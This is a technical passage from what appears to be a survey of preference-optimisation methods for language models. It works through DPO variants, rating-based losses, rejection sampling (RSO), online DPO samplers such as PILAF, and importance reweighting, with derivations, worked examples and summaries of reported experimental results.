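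The paper also shows that imperfect scores can badly mislead a policy. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the preference pairs and used it to score new responses from the policy throughout training. The KL version of RPO then beat the 8B SFT model only 57.3% of the time and the 70B model 52.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% and 85.7% when the true judge supplied the scores. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. Fisch and colleagues had better results with a learnt reward model, but they scored only stored pairs. When a policy generates new responses during training, it can move towards those that the reward model overrates.

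### Combining scores with labels

DPO with an offset keeps the preference label and uses scores to adjust the margin it asks for. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, minimise

−log σ(m − Δ)

where Δ increases with the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The scores can come from a classifier or from people's quality ratings. Most of the experiments set Δ to log d, where d is the score difference.

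This offset is negative when d is below 1, so it relaxes the requirement for close pairs and tightens it for clear ones. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the gradient weight is σ(log d) = d/(1 + d). A pair with a score difference of 0.1 has a weight of 0.09, while one with a difference of 2 has a weight of 0.67. DPO gives both a weight of 0.5. For a pair with one label, the loss still falls towards zero as m grows, so the offset does not make the margin finite.

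Amini and colleagues tested the offset method on film reviews with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. For each size, they trained models at 14 values of β and identified the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. The offset method produced 100%, 66% and 100% of these. In a test on toxic text, it almost halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to the offset method. Because DPO improved so much with so little extra data, the training settings may explain part of the earlier gap.

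The advantage was less clear on TL;DR, where the offsets came from people's ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to DPO's 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. With 100 posts per comparison, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the scores passes through the offset to the policy. A larger multiplier on Δ raised both the reward and the KL divergence, so part of the method's effect is to move the policy further from the reference model.

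Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, explain this movement with a similar loss, which they call rating DPO. They add a rating r̂ to the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation, which gives

−log σ( m − (β/β₁)[r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)] )

This is DPO with an offset proportional to the rating gap. A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. With enough labels, the best margin is the true reward difference plus β/β₁ times the rating gap. If the ratings are exactly right, the loss recovers the optimal policy for a smaller β, equal to ββ₁/(β + β₁). In the three-response example with β = β₁ = 1, rating DPO would produce (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), which is π* for β = 0.5.

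Under the same formula, a rating gap with the right size but the wrong sign cancels the evidence from the labels when β₁ = β, and the margin is zero. When β₁ = β/4, the margin is −3 times the true difference, so the policy strongly favours the worse response. Viano and colleagues found a similar pattern when they swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the training pairs. With β₁ = 1/40, performance fell quickly as more ratings were swapped, but with β₁ = 1/10 it hardly changed.

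They also propose a second loss, ML-RDPO, which treats each rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward difference with variance V. It adds a distillation term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(m) + (r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − m)²/(2V)

The added term keeps the margin finite. For a pair with one label, a rating gap of 1 and V = 1, the loss is lowest at m ≈ 1.23. Pairs without ratings can use the DPO term alone. In a test on Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when half the pairs had no ratings.

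The paper's bounds explain why ratings can be much more informative than labels. The bound on DPO's error grows exponentially with R, the largest possible reward, because large reward differences produce very few dissenting labels, but for ML-RDPO the corresponding factor can be as small as R² + V. This result assumes that the ratings are correct on average, that their errors are normally distributed and independent of the labels, and that the policy class contains the optimal policy.

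Rating DPO's bound is set by the smaller of DPO's error and the ratings' mean squared error, so by this measure bad ratings need not make it worse than DPO. But the guarantee requires β₁ to match the ratio of the two errors, which developers do not know. It also measures performance against the objective with the smaller β.

Viano and colleagues then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's scores as the ratings. Across two benchmarks, rating DPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO came first in two and RPO in one. Methods that used only labels or only ratings did worse. The labels in this dataset come from the same GPT-4 scores, so the experiment shows the value of keeping information that DPO discards but doesn't test the value of adding an independent source. Viano and colleagues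 tuned β₁ and V on one of the models but ran DPO at β = 0.1. Rating DPO used β₁ = 0.1, which makes its effective β 0.05 if the ratings are accurate. A fairer test would also run DPO at β = 0.05, to separate the benefit of the ratings from the benefit of weaker regularisation.

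## Sampling pairs from the estimated optimal policy: rejection sampling (RSO)

With a reward model that can label any pair, developers can also choose which responses to compare. DPO normally uses whatever responses the preference dataset contains. Liu and colleagues argue that the responses should come from π*. Because they cannot sample from π* before estimating it, they approximate it by drawing responses from the SFT model and discarding most of those that score badly. They call the method statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO).

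### Whether the pairs have to come from π*

Liu and colleagues treat estimating π* as density estimation, in which a model learns a distribution from samples of it. They conclude that a maximum-likelihood estimate of π* requires preference pairs drawn from π*. Neither DPO nor SLiC-HF has such pairs, because DPO trains on responses from other models and SLiC-HF trains at best on responses from the SFT model.

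This conclusion does not follow, because DPO does not fit the distribution of the responses. It fits the labels, given the responses. If a policy μ generated both responses independently, the probability of drawing y₁ and then y₂, with a label that prefers y₁, is

μ(y₁|x) × μ(y₂|x) × σ(r̂_θ(x,y₁) − r̂_θ(x,y₂))

The first two factors do not contain θ, so they are constants in the log-likelihood and do not affect which weights maximise it. The DPO loss is therefore a proper likelihood for any source of pairs. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the preference equation behind the loss does not depend on how the responses were distributed.

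Later theoretical work also finds that the response pairs need not come from the optimal policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that π* minimises the DPO loss whatever the source of the responses. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) derives convergence rates that differ by source, but the target is always the true reward plus a constant. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes only that the two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), nevertheless repeats the original claim that the problem theoretically requires data from the optimal policy.

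If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the pairs cover the responses, then, the source affects how quickly the estimate improves and not where it ends up. There is still a good reason to prefer responses that π* would produce. When the estimated rewards contain small errors, the resulting policy falls short of π* on the objective by about

(variance of the reward errors over responses drawn from π*) / (2β)

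An error on a response that π* almost never gives matters little, so it makes sense to compare responses that π* gives often. This may also speed up training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, in a simplified model, one gradient step changes a response's implicit reward in proportion to how often the response appears in the pairs.

Even so, π* is not the most efficient source of pairs. In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose 1,000 labels are enough when labellers compare the three pairs equally often. By large-sample theory, DPO then needs about 1,020 labels on pairs drawn from π*, or about 1,190 on pairs drawn from the reference policy, for the same expected shortfall (leaving out pairs of identical responses). At β = 0.1, two independent draws from π* would both be C more than 99.9% of the time, and comparing C with itself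 gives no information.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

If no reward fits the preferences, the source changes the limit as well. Suppose that people prefer B to A and C to B 73% of the time, as before, but are evenly split between A and C, where the Bradley–Terry model requires 88% for C. With unlimited labels and β = 1, DPO converges to a different policy for each source. Probabilities are in the order A, B, C:

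| Source of the pairs | Implicit reward of B relative to A | Implicit reward of C relative to A | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the reference policy | 0.57 | 0.57 | (0.36, 0.38, 0.26) |
| (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), the earlier π* | −0.06 | 0.55 | (0.44, 0.25, 0.31) |

When the pairs come from the reference policy, DPO rates B and C equally, although 73% of people prefer C to B. When they come from the second source, it rates A slightly above B, although 73% prefer B to A. In each case, DPO fits the most frequent pair best and makes larger errors on the others.

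Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove the general result that, if every response has some chance of appearing, DPO's solution with infinite data is the same for all sources if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The "only if" part holds because a source can put nearly all its weight on any two responses, and DPO must then match the preference between those two. A solution that is the same for all sources must therefore match every pair, which is possible only if some reward accounts for all the preferences. A limited policy class can also make the solution depend on the source, because the frequencies of the pairs then determine which compromise DPO reaches, as Gopalan and colleagues show.

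Real preferences probably never follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so this is a better argument for RSO than the one about maximum likelihood. If the model must make errors, developers would rather have them on responses the trained policy seldom gives.

For IPO, the source of the pairs matters even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because IPO's reward for a response is its average probability of being preferred to a response drawn from μ. In the original three-response example, replacing pairs from the reference policy with pairs from π* widens the gap in this average between C and B from 0.19 to 0.22 and narrows the gap between B and A from 0.21 to 0.19. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the preferences, a source that favours better responses widens the gaps between the best responses, which makes the policy more concentrated.

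### How RSO works

RSO starts from an SFT model and a set of human comparisons. The main version in Liu and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a ranking model on the human comparisons, as in SLiC-HF, to give the probability that one response is better than another.
2. For each prompt, draw 64 responses from the SFT model.
3. Score each response by comparing it with a baseline response, also drawn at random from the SFT model.
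4. Accept or reject each response at random, with a probability that depends on its score, until eight have passed.
5. Group the eight into four pairs, let the ranking model pick the better response in each, and train the policy on the result with the DPO or hinge loss.

The score in step 3 is the log-odds that a response beats the baseline y_b. If the ranking model gives a response a 90% chance of beating the baseline, its score is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score equals r(x,y) − r(x,y_b), so changing the baseline shifts all the scores for that prompt by the same amount and does not affect step 4.

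Step 4 is rejection sampling, a standard way to sample from one distribution using draws from another. Here the draws come from π_ref and the target is π*. The algorithm should accept each draw with a probability proportional to π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), scaled so that the largest value is 1. From the formula for π*, this ratio is exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Dividing by its largest value, exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), cancels Z(x) and leaves

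acceptance probability = exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)

The algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the response if the number is below this value. The best response always passes. At β = 0.5, a response that scores one point less passes 14% of the time, and one that scores two points less passes 2% of the time.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the accepted responses follow π* exactly:

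| Response | Reference probability | Acceptance probability | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Overall, 38% of draws pass. With a language model and a small β, the rate can be far lower. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers a prompt whose typical response scores one point below the best possible one. At β = 0.1, the acceptance rate is e^(−10), or about one response in 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to reweight samples from the reference policy.

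RSO relaxes the test to avoid running out of responses. It calculates r_max from the 64 candidates rather than all possible responses. It also removes each accepted response from the pool and recalculates r_max before the next pass, so every pass accepts at least one response. Liu and colleagues prove that the accepted responses follow the policy implied by the ranking model as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, they follow it only approximately. For example, if π* gives one response 99% of the probability, eight draws from π* would usually all be that response, but RSO selects eight different ones.

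The experiments by Liu and colleagues depart from the theory in a more basic way, because they replace DPO's single β with two values, β = 0.5 for rejection sampling and γ = 0.05 in the loss. With γ in place of β, the logistic loss is lowest at the policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/γ). RSO therefore draws pairs from an estimate of π* for β = 0.5, then trains towards π* for β = 0.05. In the three-response example, the first policy gives C a probability of 0.80 and the second gives it almost 1. The SFT samples also come from a sharpened version of the model, with a temperature of 0.7 and a choice among only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The experiments therefore do not test the claim that pairs should come from the same policy that the loss estimates.

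The labels create another gap between theory and practice. A ranking model that picks the better response gives a pair the same label every time, and the DPO margin has no finite optimum when the labels are unanimous, even if the responses are drawn from π*.

### Best-of-N as a limiting case

In step 4, β sets how selective RSO is. As β goes to infinity, every acceptance probability goes to 1, and RSO trains on ordinary SFT samples. As β goes to zero, only the highest-scoring remaining response passes in each round, so RSO keeps the top eight of the 64. This is best-of-N sampling, which Rafailov and colleagues used as a dialogue baseline, but with several responses kept instead of one. Bai and colleagues and the Llama 2 developers called this procedure "rejection sampling", although it has no random acceptance step.

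Liu and colleagues object that best-of-N trusts the reward model completely, with no regularisation towards the SFT policy. That is true for a fixed set of candidates, but N itself limits how far the selected responses can move. Xiong and colleagues cite an upper bound on the KL divergence between a best-of-N policy and the policy that it samples from:

log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64 the bound is about 3.2. In the three-response example, the best of three draws is A with probability 0.13, B with probability 0.39 and C with probability 0.49. Best-of-three scores 1.00 on the objective at β = 1, close to the 1.03 for π* and well above the 0.39 for a policy that always answers C. Best-of-N approaches the policy that always answers C as N grows, and π* does the same as β goes to zero.

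Liu and colleagues compared β = 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on TL;DR, with γ fixed at 0.05, and found the highest win rate at β = 0.5. The same ranking model selected the responses and judged the results. This should have favoured β = 0, which keeps the top-scoring candidates, so its lower win rate is more significant. It may have done worse because the top eight responses resemble each other, so comparing them provides little information about what makes a response bad.

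### Results on TL;DR and HH

The main experiments used the same model sizes as SLiC-HF, a T5-large policy and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. On held-out human comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH, the ranking model was right 70% of the time, slightly less often than on TL;DR. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of three losses and three sources of pairs: the human comparisons themselves ("direct"), eight unfiltered responses from the SFT model, labelled by the ranking model ("SFT-sampled"), and RSO.

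The table gives win rates against the human-written summary on TL;DR and the dataset's preferred reply on HH. The judge was PaLM 2-L, a Google language model not used in the training. It compared each pair of responses eight times, with the order reversed in half of the comparisons.

| Loss | TL;DR, direct | TL;DR, SFT-sampled | TL;DR, RSO | HH, direct | HH, SFT-sampled | HH, RSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
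| Logistic (DPO) | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Hinge | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| Hinge-norm | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |

The three sources ranked in the same order with every loss on both datasets, with RSO first, but most of the differences on TL;DR are small. The paper reports results for the SFT-sampled policy with the logistic loss twice. The ranking model's score is the same both times, but the PaLM 2-L win rates are 69.0% and 68.5%, so noise in the judge's ratings may account for half a point.

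Two simpler methods that also use the ranking model did worse on TL;DR. RAFT, which trains the policy only to imitate its best-scoring sample, won 53.8% of comparisons on TL;DR and 25.0% on HH. ReST, which trains it to imitate every sample above a score threshold, won 34.4% and 15.6%. As in the SLiC-HF experiments, training on TL;DR therefore worked better when it contrasted good samples with worse ones than when it only imitated good ones.

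The pattern held for a larger policy, T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters like the ranking model. With the logistic loss, the win rates for direct, SFT-sampled and RSO pairs were 85.0%, 85.7% and 86.0% on TL;DR summarisation, and 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3% on HH dialogue. At this size, the source of the pairs still made a large difference for dialogue but very little for summarisation.

Liu and colleagues also tested the summarisation policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. With the logistic loss, the win rates were 37.4% for the direct source and 38.6% and 39.7% for the two sampled sources. This is not quite a fair test of transfer, because the sampled sources used news articles as training prompts and the direct source used only Reddit posts.

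Human raters favoured RSO more clearly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one response from each source, chose the best, and rated each from 1 to 5. Three workers judged each example. For the logistic loss, the results were:

| Source of pairs | TL;DR, chosen as best | TL;DR, average rating | HH, chosen as best | HH, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| SFT-sampled | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
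| RSO | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

The shares exaggerate the differences, because a policy whose responses are slightly better than those of two others can win most three-way choices. The gap between RSO and direct DPO on TL;DR was 0.18 points on the five-point scale. Still, raters also chose RSO most often among policies trained with the hinge-norm loss, 46% of the time on TL;DR and 33% on HH.

### Where the improvement comes from

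RSO changes several things at once, and the policy trained on SFT-sampled pairs helps to separate them. Replacing direct pairs with SFT-sampled pairs changes the source of both the responses and their labels, and RSO then adds only the rejection step.

On HH with the logistic loss, the first change raised the PaLM 2-L win rate by 15.6 points and the second raised it by 1.4. Liu and colleagues also measured win rates with a separate reward model trained on the same human comparisons. These were similar, rising from 36.1% to 58.7% with the first change and to 59.2% with the second. By both measures, over 90% of the gain on HH came before any rejection sampling.

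The experiment does not show which part of the first change mattered. The SFT-sampled responses are ones the policy is already likely to produce. Their labels come from an 11-billion-parameter model, which may be more consistent than individual crowdworkers. There are also four pairs per prompt instead of one. A test with human labels on SFT samples, or with the ranking model's labels on the stored pairs, would separate the effects of the first two. The direct policy also performed poorly on HH. When a user asked about the fastest way to send a letter, it advised them four times in one reply to ask the post office for a tracking number.

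On TL;DR, the rejection step accounts for more of the gain, 2.8 of the 4.1 points. But another experiment in the paper suggests that favouring high-scoring responses matters more than matching π*. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on all 64 SFT samples, paired at random, the win rate was 68.8%, about the same as with eight samples. It rose to 71.1% when they paired the samples in a knockout tournament, in which better responses appear in more pairs. RSO with eight samples reached 71.9%, so the tournament achieved most of the improvement even though it was not designed to match π*. Adding a tournament to RSO did not help further (71.7%).

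The human ratings complicate this account. On TL;DR, raters chose the SFT-sampled policy half as often as direct DPO, although PaLM 2-L slightly preferred the SFT-sampled policy. On HH, the average rating rose by 0.17 with SFT samples and by another 0.16 with rejection sampling. If the raters are right, fresh samples alone did not help summarisation, and rejection sampling accounted for about half the gain in dialogue. The study had 47 raters with a median of 16 tasks each, which is too few to be conclusive, but its results are a reason not to rely on the automated judges alone.

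A further explanation is that RSO improves the preferred responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the two responses separately. Better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while changes in the rejected responses had little effect. Their theory gives DPO's solution as

π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

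where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the solution is π_w, so the trained model can be no better than the preferred responses in its data. The formula assumes that the preferred and rejected responses in a pair are independent of each other. This is false when a label depends on comparing the two, so the formula is only an approximation. For independent draws from the reference policy in the three-response example, it gives (0.21, 0.30, 0.49), while DPO recovers the true π* of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The experiments are the better evidence, and they fit the results for both RSO and the tournament.

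None of these gains come from new human judgments, since the ranking model learned from the same comparisons as direct DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that a ranking model extracts more from the same labels because comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one, and Xiong and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis. With 64 candidates, RSO adds 64 generated responses and 67 calls to the ranking model per prompt. In the 2023 experiments, this took less than 10% of the total training time.

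### Later tests of rejection sampling

The 2023 experiments used T5 models that are small and old by current standards. Two later tests compared RSO with a DPO baseline that already used fresh, model-labelled samples, so they come closer to isolating the effect of the rejection step.

Xiong and colleagues trained Open-LLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on prompts from the helpfulness part of HH. They treated a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, as the source of true preferences. The DPO baseline trained on pairs that a fine-tuned version of the same 3-billion-parameter model had written and UltraRM had labelled. RSO had to label its samples with a learnt reward model instead. UltraRM then judged both policies on 5,000 test prompts:

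| Method | Average true reward | Win rate against DPO | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.15 | – | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 54% | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 63% | 240 |

RSO was slightly better than DPO, but its responses were 14% longer, and many reward models give longer responses higher scores. GPT-4 rated RSO's response higher for 36 of 100 prompts and DPO's higher for 30, with 34 ties. This difference is within the margin of error. The DPO baseline was strong because Xiong and colleagues used UltraRM itself to pick the best DPO checkpoint.

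Multi-step RSO, their own method, raises the low acceptance rate by lowering β in stages and using the distribution reached at each stage to propose responses for the next. In the earlier example with one acceptance in 22,000, using eleven stages would keep each one's acceptance rate above 37%. Multi-step RSO improved on ordinary RSO by more than three times as much as RSO improved on DPO, without producing longer responses. This suggests that poor approximation of the target may have limited RSO, though the multi-step version also trains repeatedly on new samples, which could help for other reasons.

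*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tested rejection sampling as one of several additions to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The baseline drew five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and paired the best with the worst, according to a reward model. Adding rejection sampling raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by an average of 0.09 points across four measures, the raw and length-controlled win rates from each of two judges. The individual changes ranged from −1.9 to +1.1. When the loss also divided each log-ratio by the response's length, rejection sampling lowered the average by 0.93 points. The standard errors of the GPT-4 win rates were about 0.8 points with length control and 1.5 without, so neither average change is clearly different from zero.

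The version that Zhao and colleagues tested differs from the original only in replacing each response's reward with its percentile among the candidates for the same prompt, which they found made the results more stable. A response at percentile P is then accepted with probability exp((P − 1)/τ), where τ replaces β. This rule filters candidates the same way whether they are all almost equally good or one is excellent and the rest are bad. In contrast, π* would hardly change the probabilities in the first case and would strongly favour the excellent response in the second. The test is therefore good evidence that filtering by rank adds little to DPO on fresh samples, but weaker evidence about sampling from π* itself.

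## Drawing new pairs during training: online DPO, samplers and reweighting

RSO draws its responses once, from a frozen SFT model. Online DPO draws new ones from the policy in training, so the pairs change as the policy does. It repeats a loop:

1. Draw two responses to each of a batch of prompts from the current policy.
2. Ask a labeller (a person, a reward model or a judge model) which response is better.
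3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

In fully online DPO, every training step uses new pairs. In iterative DPO, the policy answers a whole set of prompts, is trained on the labelled results, and then answers the prompts again.

Developers must also decide whether to keep the SFT model as the reference policy or replace it with the latest policy after each round. The target stays at π* only if they keep the SFT model. If they replace it and every round reaches its own target exactly, k rounds at β produce the optimal policy for β/k. In the three-response example, two such rounds at β = 1 would give (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), which is π* for β = 0.5. Some of the improvement from repeated rounds may therefore come from weaker regularisation.

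### The error that new pairs correct

When the conditions for recovering π* hold, old pairs are enough. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, π* is also a stationary point of online DPO, which trains on new pairs. The argument for new pairs concerns cases where data are limited or the model is imperfect.

Suppose that training on comparisons of B and C alone has produced the policy (0.90, 0.036, 0.064), which gives most of the probability to A, the worst response. The stored pairs cannot reveal this mistake because none of them includes A. But if two responses drawn from this policy differ, one of them is A more than 97% of the time. Labellers prefer C to A 88% of the time, whereas the policy's implicit rewards predict 15%, so the next updates lower A's probability.

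*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* derives a convergence rate for this kind of correction, assuming log-linear policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. With large enough batches, each round moves the policy closer to π*, which makes the next batch more informative. The paper puts the number of labels needed for an error of ε at about C ln(1/ε), compared with at least C/ε² for any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy, where C is larger when the initial policy covers the target less well. The online figure cannot hold for very small ε, because labels are noisy. With only two responses, estimating how often people prefer one of them is like estimating the bias of a coin, which takes about 1/ε² tosses whichever policy supplies the pairs. New pairs can at best keep C from multiplying this 1/ε² term.

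Misspecification is a separate reason to refresh the data, because it can make DPO's solution depend on where the pairs come from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point about a reward model that cannot represent the true reward. The best approximation for SFT responses is generally not the best one for a policy that has moved away from the SFT model, and adding more labels on SFT responses does not fix this.

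IPO's target depends on the source of the pairs even without misspecification, so in online training it moves with the policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO settles at a policy satisfying

π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y preferred to a response from π)/τ)

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and are rewarded for winning comparisons, minus a KL penalty. Neither player gains by deviating from it. In the three-response example at τ = 0.2, the change is small, from (0.17, 0.30, 0.52) to (0.18, 0.28, 0.54).

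### PILAF and the choice of sampler

Drawing both responses from the current policy is the simplest option, but the resulting DPO update does not follow the gradient of the true objective. For a pair of responses, let Δ be the true reward difference and m the difference in implicit reward. The gradient of the objective weights each pair by the error Δ − m. The average DPO gradient weights it by the error in the predicted preference probability, which for small errors is

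σ(Δ) − σ(m) ≈ σ′(m)(Δ − m)

The slope σ′(m) is 0.25 at m = 0 but 0.018 at m = 4. DPO therefore gives the same reward error about a fourteenth as much weight when the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses differ by 4 as when they are equal.

A sampler can cancel this factor by drawing such pairs more often, in proportion to

1/σ′(m) = 2 + e^m + e^(−m)

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, propose a mixture that does this. The constant 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one response from each of two shifted policies:

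π⁺(y|x) proportional to π_θ(y|x) (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β

π⁻(y|x) proportional to π_θ(y|x) (π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x))^β

π⁺ moves further from the reference policy in the direction that training has taken, and π⁻ moves back towards it. If the current policy in the three-response example is π* at β = 1, then π⁺ is (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) and π⁻ is the reference policy itself. PILAF draws ordinary and shifted pairs in the ratio 1 to α, where α is the average of exp(r̂_θ(x,y) − r̂_θ(x,y′)) over independent draws from π_θ.

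Language models cannot easily sample whole responses from π⁺ or π⁻, so the practical version shifts the probabilities of each next token. It combines the logits (the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities) of the policy, h_θ, and the reference model, h_ref, using (1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref for π⁺ and (1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref for π⁻. It draws ordinary and shifted pairs equally often.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove how closely the exact sampler tracks the true objective. For one prompt, let J(π_θ) be the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence. Their Theorem 2 gives

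∇(online DPO loss) = (2β/Z_θ) ∇[ −J(π_θ) + (1/(4β)) × average of ε(Δ − m)² ]

The average is over pairs from the current policy, and Z_θ is a positive number that sets the step size for the prompt. In words, a step that reduces the online DPO loss is nearly a step that increases the true objective. The approximation is only as good as ε is small. If no reward difference is wrong by more than δ, and true rewards lie between 0 and R, then

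|ε| ≤ δ / (6√3 σ′(R + δ))

For R = 2, the bound is 0.10 when δ = 0.1 and 2.1 when δ = 1. For R = 10 and δ = 1, it is about 5,800, which is too large to be useful. Shi, Song and colleagues warn that training may converge slowly or diverge in such cases. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so δ can be as large as the full range of the rewards. The theorem is therefore most informative once the policy is close to π*. Shi, Song and colleagues also prove that PILAF cannot always compensate for a policy class that lacks π*.

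Feng and colleagues also show that, with PILAF, the shortfall on the objective scales as the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. Other samplers can still need fewer labels. In the three-response example at β = 1, leaving out pairs of identical responses, PILAF needs about 1,050 labels to reach the precision that ordinary draws from π* achieve with 1,020 and equal comparisons with 1,000.

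The sampler also affects how fast gradient descent converges. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) analyse a finite set of responses with rewards between 0 and 1, one parameter per response, and exact gradients. When all pairs are equally likely, the largest error in any reward difference after T steps is at most 0.588^T. Adding pairs shifted by implicit reward, much as PILAF does, changes the bound to 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002 respectively. They also construct a three-response case in which uniform sampling cannot improve by more than a constant factor per step, which shows that the difference in speed is real. But exact gradients require unlimited labels. For noisy gradients, they prove only that the shifted sampler's error falls to 14 times the noise level.

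In their experiments, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH prompts at β = 0.1, with a reward model simulating the labeller. Because they knew the reward, they could measure the objective directly:

| Sampler | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
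| Best and worst of 8, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

The iterative results are from the second round, because in the first round the policy equals its reference and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. A lower KL divergence accounts for about three-quarters of PILAF's advantage over ordinary sampling in the iterative runs and nearly nine-tenths in the online runs, so a win rate would not have shown most of the improvement.

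Efficient pairs can also come from a sampler other than the current policy. *Coverage Improvement* constructs such a sampler before training begins, choosing pairs by how informative they are about the reward, and proves that the method converges in two rounds.

### Reweighting old pairs

When new labels are unavailable, developers can give more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, call this weighted preference optimisation. They multiply the DPO loss on each pair by w(x,y_w)w(x,y_l) and hold the weights constant when computing the gradient. In the derivation, w(x,y) is π_θ(y|x), the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x. The weighting is meant to imitate drawing pairs from the current policy and keeping only those for which the dataset has a label.

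Exact importance weighting, the standard correction for data from the wrong distribution, also divides by the probability of the responses under the policy μ that produced them:

π_θ(y_w|x) π_θ(y_l|x) / (μ(y_w|x) μ(y_l|x))

WPO omits the denominator, so its weights are correct only when μ is uniform, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. If the reference policy in the three-response example produced the pairs and the current policy is π*, exact weights make the pairs count as if they came from π*, which is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). WPO's weights make them count as if they came from (0.32, 0.31, 0.37), because responses that were common in the dataset remain over-represented.

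However, exact weights require knowing μ, and they vary enormously. If the current policy gives every token of a 200-token response 5% more probability than μ did, the response's weight is 1.05^200 ≈ 17,000, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 300 million. A few pairs would then dominate training. WPO avoids this by averaging over tokens:

w(x,y) = exp( average over t of log[ π_θ(y_t) / Σ_v π_θ(v)² ] )

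Here π_θ(y_t) is the probability of the response's token at position t, and the sum runs over all tokens v that could appear there. The sum equals the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. Dividing by it keeps the weights of the policy's own responses close to 1, even on prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

Ackermann and colleagues keep the denominator but raise their weights to the power 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02 and leaves little of the correction. In a single-run test on TL;DR, moving the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% on its own. Adding the reweighted reward model brought it to 68.6% with two training stages and 71.7% with three.

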